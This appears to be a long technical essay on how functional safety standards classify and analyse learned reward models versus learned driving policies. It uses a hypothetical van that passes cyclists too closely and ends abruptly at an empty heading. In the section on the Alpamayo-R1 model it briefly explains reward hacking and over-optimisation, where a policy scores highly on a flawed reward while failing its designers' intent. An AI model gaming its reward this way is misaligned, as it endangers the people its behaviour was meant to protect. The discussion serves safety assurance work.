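# How functional safety standards treat a learned objective compared with a learned policy

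## Background: policies, objectives and safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with machines whose safety depends on a control system working correctly. Examples of such control systems are the braking electronics of a car, the shutdown system of a chemical plant, and the interlock that stops a press when somebody opens the guard. International standards set out how engineers should build these systems. The older standards assume that people first decide what the system is for and write that down, and that engineers then build it to behave as described and show that it does.

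Machine learning changes this arrangement in two ways. Developers can train the behaviour from data instead of programming it, which produces a learned policy, a function that maps a system's observations to its actions. They can also derive the purpose from data, which produces a learned objective, a function that scores outcomes or behaviour and so defines the goal of a policy or planner. A learned objective is usually a reward model, a trained model that gives a numerical score to a state, an action or a whole stretch of behaviour.

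Most safety guidance on machine learning addresses learned behaviour. A learned objective is a more unusual case because engineers normally test a system against a description of what it should do, and a mistake in the objective is a mistake in that description.

### Policies, rewards and regret

The terms "policy" and "reward function" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and feedback. At each moment the system is in a state s and takes an action a. For a vehicle, the state might be its speed and the positions of everything nearby, and the action might be a steering angle and an acceleration. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function, written r(s,a), gives a number for taking action a in state s.

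String the states and actions of one drive together and the result is a trajectory, τ. The sum of its rewards is its return, G(τ). Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2022), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, score a whole policy by its expected return:

J(π) = E[G(τ)]

The average is over the starting states the vehicle might face and the chance events of traffic. Many formulations also give later rewards less weight, but nothing below depends on that. If J(A) is greater than J(B), policy A is better than policy B as measured by J.

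The words "according to J" matter a great deal once J comes from data. Write V(π) for the true value of a policy, meaning what the people responsible for the vehicle actually want from it. Let π* be the best available policy by V, and let π̂ be the one that the learned objective selects. Then

regret = V(π*) − V(π̂)

Regret depends on which option an objective ranks highest. An objective can therefore rank thousands of mediocre options wrongly and still have zero regret, or match human judgments almost everywhere and have large regret because it gets the one comparison that decides what the vehicle does wrong. Outside toy problems, nobody can calculate regret exactly because V is not written down anywhere, which is also why a substitute has to be learned. Knox and colleagues looked for research on how to measure whether a driving objective conforms to the interests of the people it affects,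 and found none.

Developers do write driving rewards by hand, but the results are not encouraging, so learning the objective instead is a reasonable response. A driving objective has to combine progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, passenger comfort and the effects on everyone outside the vehicle into a single number. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that in 13 of them the reward included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the lane centre, as well as measures of what the drive should achieve. Such hints can change which policy scores best without the designer noticing. Hand-tuning is also difficult. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) report from experience at the self-driving company Motional that adjusting the weights to fix one behaviour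 often makes another worse.

### Two ways to learn a reward

One way is to ask people to compare. A person watches two short clips, A and B, and picks the better one. The developers then train a model R so that the scores it gives predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, equal scores give each option in a pair a one-half probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to about 95%. For each pair, the training loss is −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)), which is near zero when the model assigns a high probability to the human choice and grows as that probability falls.

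The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. *RLBFF* (2025), a paper on reward models for language models, notes that a score such as −14.5 can therefore be interpreted only by comparing it with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. This is awkward for a safety engineer, because a preference score has no equivalent of the red line on a pressure gauge. Someone would have to do further work to establish a level that separates safe from unsafe.

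The other way is to watch experts. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a skilled driver is already maximising some unknown reward, and works backwards to find it. In the version that Phan-Minh and colleagues use, called maximum entropy, the computer lays out a set of trajectories the driver could have taken and assigns the one closest to the real drive, τ*, the probability

P(τ*) = exp R(τ*) / Σ exp R(τ)

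where the sum runs over the whole set. Training raises this probability across the recorded drives, and R rises for the sort of thing experts do and falls for the alternatives they passed over.

With only two candidates, A and B, the fraction is exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)). Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp R(A) gives σ(R(A) − R(B)), which is the preference formula. The mathematics is the same, but different people make the choice under different conditions. A viewer at a screen can judge a near miss that no expert would demonstrate, but doesn't feel the braking as a driver in traffic does. Expert drivers supply almost no examples of bad driving, so the model has to extrapolate to plans that nobody drove.

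### Where a learned objective can sit

A training-time objective helps to produce a policy and is then absent from the delivered system. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is a driving model of this kind. It takes in camera images, writes out a short explanation of what the car should do and why, and produces a trajectory covering the next six seconds or so. Its developers first trained it to imitate recorded driving and written explanations, then refined it by reinforcement learning. The reward in that second phase had three parts:

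- An existing large reasoning model graded the explanation from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation, following a written rubric.
- A simple rule gave one point if the explanation matched the motion and zero if it did not.
- A hand-written formula penalised collisions, jerky motion and distance from the expert's path.

Only the grade for the explanation came from a learned model, and nobody had trained that model on people's driving preferences for the purpose. Alpamayo-R1 is therefore a partial case, which combines one learned objective with two conventional ones. The average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 when the developers added the learned reward. A large reasoning model also assigned the grades in this evaluation, so the increase is good evidence that training moved the policy towards what such models score highly, but weaker evidence about the driving. The developers also penalised the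 policy for straying far from its imitation-trained starting point, because training on a noisy or biased reward can lead to over-optimisation. In the extreme case, called reward hacking, the policy scores highly on the reward function but fails to do what the designers wanted.

Alpamayo 1.5 keeps the same architecture and adds reinforcement learning to align the model's explanations with its actions, according to *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for models of this type. Alpamayo 2 Super followed in 2026 with 32 billion parameters, and NVIDIA now offers it for commercial use. Alongside the model, NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* introduced AlpaGym, a training framework in which the simulated world responds to the car's actions and developers can swap in their own reward functions.

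Some methods leave no separate objective to inspect. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys techniques that adjust the policy directly from pairs of preferred and rejected trajectories, without a reward model. People's preferences still set the goal, but an assessor can examine only the finished policy and the list of pairs.

A run-time objective ships with the product and scores candidate actions during operation. The clearest example, though now a historical one, is Motional's planner, DriveIRL. In a typical scene it generates between 50 and 150 trajectories along the route, ranging from a hard brake to moderate acceleration. A hand-written filter discards the unsafe ones. A trajectory passes if the car could follow it for one second and then brake firmly, while the vehicles around it brake hard, and still keep at least 1.5 metres from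 the vehicle ahead. A small neural network of about 88,700 parameters then scores the remaining trajectories, and the car follows the one with the best score. The network learned to score trajectories by inverse reinforcement learning from about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas.

The network's inputs limit what its learned objective can take into account. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed the time-to-collision measurement and retrained, the collision rate in replayed traffic rose from 0.001 to 0.055. On the Las Vegas Strip without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles, and humans took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and humans took over only in zones that required it. These drives show that a learned objective can steer a real car through heavy traffic, but they cover far too few miles to reveal anything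 about rare hazards.

A learned objective can also score a system during testing or monitoring without steering it. *DriveJudge* (2026) is a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) trained to rate driving quality. It was better at picking the trajectory that people prefer than both a standard rule-based score and DriveCritic, an earlier evaluator trained on pairwise human preferences. In one published example, the rule-based score heavily penalises a manoeuvre, while DriveJudge gives it full marks on the grounds that the context justified it. Such a rating will often be right, but an evaluator that missed a real fault would look the same from outside.

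The same model can be used in more than one of these places. Yang and colleagues list DriveCritic both as a source of reward in training and as a way to choose among candidate trajectories at run time. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes AlpaJudge as a "human-calibrated evaluation and reward model". AlpaJudge supplied rewards for the compact Alpamayo 2 Edge, selected its training examples and evaluated its reasoning. Reusing a model saves work, but if the model gives some quality too little weight, training will not instil that quality and the evaluation will not show that it is missing.

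### Functional safety in brief

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and engineers identify hazards at the level of the whole system. For example, a wrong output from a van's neural network is at most a cause of a hazard, such as the van passing too close to a cyclist. A safety function is something the system does to reduce the risk from a hazard to a tolerable level, such as braking automatically before a collision.

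The general standard, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, for how dependable a safety function must be. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 1 corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours and one in a million, and SIL 4 to between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Carmakers use a related scale, the automotive safety integrity level, which runs from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Analysts assign the level by rating how severe the injury could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could happen, and how easily the driver or somebody else could avert the harm.

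Failures are either random or systematic. Random hardware failures happen when a component wears out or breaks unpredictably, and engineers can estimate their rate from statistics. Systematic failures come from mistakes in specification, design or manufacture. Every copy of the product contains the mistake, which causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. Data on component lifetimes can't give a rate for these failures, so the standards prescribe traceable requirements, independent reviews and particular kinds of test, all of which become stricter as the level rises. Errors in a trained model are systematic in this sense, so a reward model that misjudges cyclists will do so in every vehicle of the fleet.

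An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a developer uses to persuade others that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. AMLAS, a University of York method for building assurance cases for learned components, was designed for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies trained by reward. In its worked example, a small wheeled vehicle must reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The safety argument depends on evidence that the trained policy meets requirements like these.

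Five documents matter most for what follows:

- IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, in any industry that lacks a standard of its own.
- ISO 26262 adapts that approach to road vehicles and deals with hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction.
- ISO 21448 deals with the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, which means hazards that arise although nothing has broken, whether from functional insufficiencies or from foreseeable misuse.
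- ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces unchanged, is a technical report that helps developers apply AI in safety-related systems, partly by sorting it into usage levels and technology classes.
- ISO/PAS 8800 gives makers of road vehicles a framework for the safety of AI elements, to use together with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

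The introduction to TR 5469 warns that a learned model is only as good as the information used to build it, and that adding more common observations can bias the model against rare but real and critical conditions. This warning applies to both policies and objectives.

### A van that undervalues cyclists

Suppose a self-driving delivery van operates in a city. Several times a second, its planner generates candidate plans, a reward model scores them, and the van follows the highest-scoring plan. The developers trained the reward model on people's comparisons of short driving clips. Of the 10,000 pairs they collected, 20 show a cyclist. The rest show junctions, queues and parked cars. In these, viewers mostly preferred the quicker and smoother clip, and they didn't mind a vehicle passing a parked car with 70 centimetres to spare.

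Training reduces the reward model's average penalty over all 10,000 pairs, of which only 20 involve cyclists. If the model cannot distinguish a generous gap from a tight one, and so rates every cyclist pair as a tie, its penalty on each is about 0.69. If it predicts the human choice with 95% confidence, the penalty is about 0.05. Learning about cyclists therefore lowers the average penalty by only about 0.0013, which gives training very little incentive to fit those pairs.

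Suppose the van comes up behind a cyclist while a car approaches in the opposite lane. It can wait and then pass with a gap of 1.5 metres, or carry on at once and pass at 70 centimetres. If the true scores are 2 for the wide pass and −1 for the close one, about 95% of people would choose the wide pass. But the learned scores are 1 and 1.5 respectively, so the model predicts that only 38% would. The planner therefore takes the close pass, and the regret is 3. Every component has worked as designed: the cameras detected the cyclist, the planner found the plan with the highest score, and the steering followed it.

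Compare a second van, whose developers trained its policy directly on recorded driving. In the notation of Yang and colleagues, they minimised

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π(oᵢ))

where oᵢ is what the sensors observed at some moment, yᵢ is what the human driver did, and L measures the difference between that and the policy's output. Cyclists are just as scarce in these recordings, and this van may well handle them badly. It may pull out late or leave an erratic gap, and small errors can compound, because each one carries the van into positions where the recorded drivers seldom were.

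But the recordings still contain drivers who left a proper gap, so engineers can measure the van's gap against theirs and see the shortfall. By contrast, if the first van's engineers compare its behaviour with its own objective, they will find perfect agreement. The contrast is not absolute, because the second van's developers also chose a purpose when they decided whose driving to record and how to define L. But they made that choice themselves, and a reviewer can read it and object.

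More imitation training makes the second van drive more like the people it imitates. The first van relies on optimisation, which Knox and colleagues describe as "only as good as the performance metric it is optimizing". A better planner, with more candidates and a finer search, brings that van closer to whatever the reward model scores highest, which may be a pass at 50 centimetres.

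## Which learned systems the standards admit

Before the first van's developers analyse any hazards, they have to find out whether a functional safety standard permits the use of a reward model at all. The natural starting point is IEC 61508, the general standard, but its published edition dates from 2010 and covers AI only briefly.

### One table entry from 2010

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, lists techniques for each stage of development and grades each one for each SIL. Table A.2, on software architecture, includes "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at every higher level. That grade is weaker than a ban. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*,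 a university course text, explains it as strong advice against a technique, and a developer who uses the technique anyway should justify the choice.

The table supports a narrower reading of the entry than the blog post's, which treats it as guidance on any use of AI. The neighbouring entries are all ways for software to handle faults while it is running, such as detecting them, retrying a failed operation or falling back to a reduced service. "Fault correction" therefore seems to mean a program using AI to repair its own errors. Neither van does this, so the entry, read literally, covers neither.

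The rest of Part 3 is a bigger obstacle than the entry on fault correction. It applies to any software in a safety-related system, and many of its techniques depend on code that a person wrote and another person can read. An annex in the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 assesses which techniques in the tables carry over to AI. Interface testing and performance testing do. Coding standards work for the C++ libraries underneath a neural network but are very difficult to apply to the network itself, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. Even if IEC deleted the entry on fault correction, a developer with a trained model would still be unable to complete much of the standard. According to the annex, that entry is under review for future editions.

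### The third edition and TS 22440

The drafts of the third edition fill this gap with the technology classes from TR 5469, which express how far known methods can assure a technology. Existing standards suffice for class I, class II needs extra methods, and no known methods are good enough for class III. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of Part 1 that national committees voted on between February and May of that year, applies to software of "technology class I" and, in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, to class II.

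Class III appears in the draft scope only in a note, which allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. The van's computer could therefore have a SIL rating even if the reward model running on it did not. A buyer could use that rating to estimate how often the hardware is likely to fail, but not to judge how the van behaves around cyclists.

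The draft scope of Part 3 is worded differently. In the version that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment, the item begins "Does apply to", names class I, and then lists classes II and III after a semicolon with no verb. TS 22440 appears only in a note, as a source of further details. A reader could conclude that Part 3 admits all three classes, or that the words "does not apply to" are missing before the last two. The two parts also cite different clauses of Part 4 for the definitions of the classes. Part 1 cites 3.2.15 to 3.2.17, and Part 3 cites 3.2.14 to 3.2.16. In the IEC draft of Part 4, clause 3.2.17 defines a way of checking the output of a software tool, so Part 1 seems to be off by one.

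The wording of Part 1 is the safer guide. Engineers must use Part 3 together with Part 1, and it would be odd for Part 3, which covers software, to admit class III when TR 5469 offers no adequate methods for that class. But software engineers will open Part 3 first, and a reward model could easily end up in class III, so the published text needs to be clearer than the draft.

IEC has since moved to final drafts, registering the final text of Part 3 on 1 June 2026 and closing the vote on Parts 1, 2 and 3 on 13 November. The catalogue entries for that stage still list the third edition as in development and the 2010 edition as published, so a developer who needs a certificate in December 2026 works to the 2010 edition.

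The summaries of changes suggest that the new edition will leave most of the work on AI to others. Part 1 lists a clarification about AI among its main changes, but it limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and to references to outside guidance. The clauses it cites for hazard and risk analysis concern human factors and security. The list for Part 3 does not mention AI. It does mention guidance on "data driven systems", but the matching annex in the 2025 IEC draft is about systems that engineers configure with application data. Configuring a system in this way, for example by setting the trip pressure of a shutdown system, is different from training a network.

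The outside guidance is mainly TS 22440, which will have three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, it is being written by a joint working group of members from the international committee on AI and the IEC committee responsible for IEC 61508. The German standards body DIN, in its entry *Artificial intelligence*, says the first part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, and AI that engineers use to "design, develop and verify" safety functions. For that last use, the scope of TR 5469 has only "design and develop". The addition of "verify" matters for reward models because developers also use them to grade finished driving systems.

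TS 22440 is behind the standard that depends on it in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the catalogue entry for the part containing examples, shows that voting and comment on the committee draft closed in April 2026. A committee draft is an early text that still needs at least an approval vote. If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is ready, the standard will admit class II systems on conditions that their developers cannot yet read.

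### Usage levels and technology classes

Until then, TR 5469 contains the most detailed published scheme for deciding how functional safety should treat an AI component. As a technical report, it imposes no requirements, and it presents the scheme as an example. It is usable for a van because it draws on ISO 26262 as well as IEC 61508.

The scheme has two axes. The usage level depends on what the AI does in relation to a safety function:

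| Usage level | How developers use the AI | Learning during operation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety-related system, where it can take part in automated decisions | No |
| A2 | Inside the safety-related system, without automated decisions (for example, diagnostics) | No |
| B1 | Only during development, for a function that can make automated decisions | No |
| B2 | Only during development, for a function that cannot | No |
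| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | No |
| D | Outside the safety function, with segregation that prevents any effect on it | Possible |

The last column comes from two footnotes. At every level except D, the scheme covers only "static (offline)" learning, meaning that training happens only during development. A van that adjusted its reward model on the road would fall outside the scheme unless its developers could show that the model had no effect on safety.

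The table's other axis is the technology class. For class I, developers apply existing standards at any usage level. For class II at levels A1 to C, they apply existing standards where they can and add an "appropriate set of requirements" to cover the rest. For class III at these levels, no adequate set of methods was known when the report came out in 2024, according to the table. At level D the class makes no difference, because existing standards are enough to show that the AI can't interfere.

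A component can contain elements of several classes. The libraries that multiply the matrices in a neural network are ordinary software and belong in class I, while the trained network that uses them more likely belongs in class II or III. The class depends on whether people can check what the training produced. If engineers set the parameters of a simple model by hand, the usual reviews apply and the model is class I. If an algorithm finds the parameters but engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards, the model may still qualify for class I. When the parameters are too complex to understand, as they often are in neural networks, developers need other methods.

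Designers can therefore choose a learned objective that is simple enough to review. Suppose the van's reward were a weighted sum of five quantities: progress, smoothness, gap to cyclists, gap to parked cars and time. Training could set the weights from people's comparisons, and a reviewer could then read them, see that the cyclist weight was close to zero and refuse to approve the objective. Such an objective could reasonably be placed in class I even though it is learned. The neural network in Motional's DriveIRL planner has far too many parameters for anyone to review in this way. However, a readable objective can still be a bad one, and five weights cannot express much of what people care about in traffic.

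TR 5469 describes how to derive the extra requirements for class II. It divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they want, choose methods that address them, and derive acceptance criteria. They then fit the criteria into an overall argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. For the first van, they might want enough cyclists among the compared clips at the data stage, a good fit on those clips at the training stage, and higher scores for wide passes than for close ones at the output stage. All of this is feasible, so a reward model can in principle belong to class II. Whether a particular model does depends on whether its developers can name the right properties and find methods that establish them, and an assessor who doubts that they can will put the model in class III.

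### Where the two vans fall

The second van, which learned to drive by imitation, is clearly level A1 because its policy is in the vehicle, acts without waiting for anybody, and is responsible for keeping a safe distance.

The first van's run-time objective also belongs in A1. That level is defined by whether automated decision-making "using AI technology" is possible, and here the reward model's score determines which plan is chosen. The van's developers could object that the model only outputs numbers and decides nothing, and might therefore ask for A2, the level for diagnostic functions. This objection is weak because the conventional planner only picks the plan with the highest number.

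There is a better argument for classifying the planner at level C. TR 5469 deals with AI in safety functions, which IEC 61508 distinguishes from the ordinary control of the equipment. If the van has a separate emergency brake built by conventional means, its developers can say that the brake is the safety function and the planner is part of ordinary control. TR 5469's example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often that system has to act. A planner that passes close to cyclists changes how often the brake has to act.

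An "indirect" effect on safety can be large. Suppose the brake fails on one demand in 1,000. A van that drives carefully enough to need the brake only once a year will have an unprotected emergency about once in 1,000 years of driving. If a poor objective makes it need the same brake 50 times a year, it will have one about every 20 years. In a fleet of 1,000 vans, that is about 50 unprotected emergencies a year instead of one. The argument also assumes that the brake can deal with the hazard, but a brake that prevents a frontal collision may not stop the van from passing 70 centimetres from a cyclist. Where no other function protects the cyclist, the planner does, so its objective belongs in A1.

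Some developers may claim level D, arguing that a filter removes every unsafe plan before the reward model scores it. Level D would be the most valuable classification, because it accepts class III technology and learning during operation, but it is also the hardest to defend. Motional's filter checked that the car could brake behind the vehicle ahead. Such a filter leaves the choice between a wide pass and a close one entirely to the learned score, so it does not segregate the objective from the hazard in this example.

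Developers use a training-time objective only during development, not in the vehicle, so it belongs in level B. On a plain reading it is B1, because the resulting policy makes automated decisions. The policy needs its own classification, normally A1. The project therefore has two learned components at different levels, and evidence for one cannot substitute for evidence for the other.

The wording of B1 is open to dispute. It refers to "automated decision-making of the function developed using AI technology", which most naturally means that the function in the product makes the decisions, but someone could instead ask whether the development tool makes them. Both readings give the same level for a reward model in reinforcement learning, because it rewards millions of attempts without a person approving each one. They give different levels for a model that only grades finished systems, such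 as DriveJudge. An engineer can ignore its rating, which suggests B2, but the driving system it grades acts automatically, which by the literal text means B1. TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements" at both levels in class II, so the choice of level matters little until someone writes those requirements. The separate rules for development tools may matter more.

The scheme classifies each use of a model separately. NVIDIA uses AlpaJudge in several ways, all during development. If a manufacturer also put such a model in the car to choose among candidate plans, that use would need its own A1 classification, and the evidence that had satisfied an assessor about the model's use as a development tool would probably not be enough.

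### Purpose and behaviour in the same cell

Each van has a neural network at level A1, and each network is class II at best. Both vans therefore fall in the same cell of the table, so the same prescriptions apply to them.

The usage level captures where the AI sits in the system and whether it can make decisions, and the class captures how well existing methods can assure it. Both are sensible things to record, but neither shows whether the component learned how to behave or what to aim for. The two vans may still be rated differently in practice, since desired properties are easier to name for a policy than for an objective. Even then, an assessor could follow the scheme carefully without ever recording that the first van's network defines the planner's objective.

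The report says that a model's parameters often contain "knowledge related to the objective" of the system, and gives this as the reason they need more scrutiny than the code that runs them. This comes close to distinguishing parameters that encode a goal from parameters that encode a way of reaching one, but the report does not make that distinction.

It comes closer still in its definition of autonomy, which it takes from ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology. A system with full automation can perform its entire mission without outside intervention. An autonomous system can also modify "its operating domain or its goals" without outside intervention, control or oversight. By this definition, most of what people call autonomous driving is only automation, and neither van is autonomous. The first van's goals came from data, but its developers froze them before delivery,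 and the van cannot change them.

The definition covers goals that change, but a learned objective is usually wrong from the start and stays wrong. The definition does cover a van that updates its reward model from passengers' ratings while it drives, because the van would be modifying its own goals. The van would also violate the restriction to offline learning at levels A1 to C. That restriction would equally exclude a policy that kept learning on the road, so here too the scheme treats learned objectives and learned policies alike.

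The most likely commercial arrangement falls between a frozen objective and one that learns on the road. The developers collect new comparisons from the fleet, retrain the reward model every month and send it to all the vans. Each version is static while in use, so the restriction permits it. TR 5469 treats planned updates as modifications, for which developers define a procedure in advance, analyse the impact of each change and repeat the tests that it might affect. For a policy, this works much as it does for ordinary software, because the tests compare new behaviour with a fixed idea of good behaviour. A new reward model may change that idea. If the team also uses it to grade the new version, a van that has become worse at passing cyclists can get a higher grade than before.

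A less obvious case is a reward model with fixed weights that takes a record of past passenger ratings as an input. No training takes place in the van, but the behavior the model rewards gradually changes as the record grows. The footnote on static learning does not obviously cover this case, and a careful assessor would want it treated as learning during operation.

### Aviation and machinery

Other industries set different limits. In aviation, the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024, covers both supervised learning and unsupervised learning (finding patterns in data without labels) but defers reinforcement learning. It applies only to systems that assist people or work in a team with them. Drafts of the industry standard in preparation, SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, cover only supervised learning that finishes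 before use.

A restriction to supervised learning can admit a learned objective, although people associate learned objectives with reinforcement learning. The first van's reward model qualifies because it learned from pairs of clips, each labelled with the one a person preferred. The second van's policy also qualifies, since it learned from recorded observations labelled with what the driver did. A policy trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model does not qualify. An aviation developer could thus find that the rules on learning admit the objective and exclude the policy trained on it, even though a mistake in the objective would have caused the policy's bad behaviour. An aircraft equivalent of either van would still face the limit on how independently it may act, because both vans drive without a human partner.

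Inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case. The maximum entropy version is mathematically a classifier that uses the expert's choice as the label, so a regulator would probably be more worried by the name than the method warrants.

Under the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from January 2027, the test is instead whether a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". An independent body must assess such components before sale. The regulation excludes ordinary road vehicles, so a comparable case is a warehouse robot that chooses its routes with a frozen reward model.

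The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The everyday meaning suggests behaviour that keeps changing after delivery, and the safety requirements support this reading, since they require manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour once it is on the market. A frozen reward model does not evolve in that sense. The recitals support a broader reading, because they justify the stricter treatment by features such as opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both. The first reading fits the words better, and it places the robot's reward model outside the special category. Under either reading, the model would fall outside the category if it only made deliveries quicker and another component kept people safe, because the category covers only learning that ensures a safety function.

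The regulation does contain one rule related to purpose. A control system with self-evolving behaviour must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. A robot that left its aisle to pursue a learned goal other than deliveries would break this rule. But the rule would still allow a robot to pass within 70 centimetres of a worker because its reward model scored the shorter route higher, since the robot would be doing its assigned job within its assigned area.

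## Hazard analysis of a reward model

Once the van's developers know which standards apply, they carry out a hazard analysis. They list the ways the system could hurt somebody, trace each one back to its causes and decide how much risk reduction it needs. Engineers devised the main methods for weapons, chemical plants and vehicles, whose parts can crush, burn or poison people. A reward model only produces a number, which raises the question of whether these methods can assess it.

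### Hazard or cause

The argument against treating a reward model's score as a hazard is that a hazard must be a state of the whole system. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) lists this as the first of three criteria for a hazard in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. A hazard must also lead to a loss in some worst-case environment and be a state that people want to prevent. "The van is 70 centimetres from a moving cyclist" meets all three criteria, but "the reward model gives the close pass a score of 1.5" fails the first because it describes only one component.

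The effect of that score also depends on what uses it. In the van, it leads to a pass at 70 centimetres. In another van, whose planner never proposes a gap under 1.2 metres, the same wrong score would have no effect. In a test laboratory, where the model only grades recorded drives, it would produce a wrong mark in a report. An analyst who examined only the reward model could not tell which of these would happen.

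A reward model outputs numbers that are harmless on their own, but so does a learned policy. A steering angle of four degrees, for example, is harmless in a parked van. Engineers still analyse the policy as a possible cause of a hazard, as they do a pressure sensor or a relay, and they can analyse a reward model the same way.

To trace the effect of a wrong score, the analyst needs to understand not only the vehicle and the traffic, as for a wrong steering angle, but also the optimiser, which is either the planner that searches for high scores or the training algorithm that shapes a policy to earn them. It is therefore sensible to analyse the reward model and its optimiser together.

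Practitioners sometimes use "hazard" more loosely. *Rewards and reprimands*, a University of York blog post about a medical AI, describes the lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a potential safety hazard. By the STPA criteria, this is a missing safeguard, and the hazard is a patient receiving the wrong dose. A team that lists "the reward is wrong" as a hazard can't rate its severity, because that description doesn't include any harm to a person.

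### HARA gives both vans the same rating

ISO 26262 assigns the ASIL through hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Analysts take a hazardous event, meaning a hazard in a particular driving situation, and rate its severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure to the situation from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3 (hardly anyone could avert the harm). They then look up the ASIL in a table. If none of the ratings is zero, the result depends only on their sum. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while a lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

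For the van, the event is a close pass in city traffic. A cyclist who goes under the wheels may die, so the severity is S3. A delivery van overtakes cyclists on most of its trips, which supports an exposure of E4. The van has no driver to intervene, and a cyclist between the van and a row of parked cars has no room to move away, so the controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. An analyst who thought most cyclists could brake or steer clear would choose C2, which gives ASIL C.

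None of these ratings depends on why the van came so close, so the van with the learned objective and the van that imitates human drivers get the same level. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 states more generally that the level of functional safety a system needs is independent of whether it uses AI. This seems right, since the cyclist's injuries are the same either way.

Analysts may estimate exposure from how people drive, but a learned system can drive differently. Suppose human drivers spend 8% of their time near cyclists, which is E3. If the reward model also scores routes and gives a higher score to a quick street with a busy cycle lane, the share could rise to 15%, which is E4, and ASIL C would become ASIL D. A learned policy could also choose such streets more often, so the developers of either van should measure exposure again on the finished system.

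Parts that could cause the event inherit its ASIL. In the first van, these include the reward model if a wrong objective counts as a malfunction under ISO 26262, which is debatable. In the second van, they include the policy network. HARA therefore establishes how much assurance the reward model needs, but it does not help the developers find what is wrong with it.

### Guidewords for what the reward values

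A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is better suited to finding faults. In the chemical industry, where the method originated, a team combines each flow in a plant with a fixed list of guidewords to prompt questions. For coolant flowing through a pipe, the team asks what would happen if there were no coolant, less than intended, or more, if it flowed in reverse, or if the pipe contained something else.

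A reward model has no pipes, but the team can treat the value it places on something as the flow. For the van, take the value that the reward model places on distance from a cyclist:

| Guideword | Deviation in what the reward values | What the van does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Distance from the cyclist has no effect on the score | Takes whichever pass is quickest |
| Less | Distance counts, but for less than people think it should | Passes close whenever waiting would cost more than a few seconds |
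| More | Distance counts for too much | Swings into the oncoming lane, or follows the cyclist for miles |
| Reverse | The score rises as the gap shrinks | Prefers a close pass even when a wide one takes no longer |
| Other than | The score depends on something that went along with distance in the clips, such as slowing down | Slows down politely, then passes at 70 centimetres |

The table's "more" row shows the risk of fixing the "less" row by adding a large penalty. The "other than" row describes a fault that a team could easily miss, because the van would look careful on video.

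The table also shows that a single bad decision doesn't identify the fault. In the running example, the reward model scores the close pass 0.5 higher than the wide one. If it gives 0.5 for the time saved and nothing for the gap, the deviation is "no". If it gives 1.5 for time and subtracts 1 for the small gap, the deviation is "less". If it gives 0.2 for time and adds 0.3 for the small gap, the deviation is "reverse". These faults need different repairs. The developers could tell them apart by comparing the scores of plans that take equally long and differ only in the gap. The second van is easier to analyse, because the gap that its policy leaves is already in metres.

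### FMEA and the steps of training

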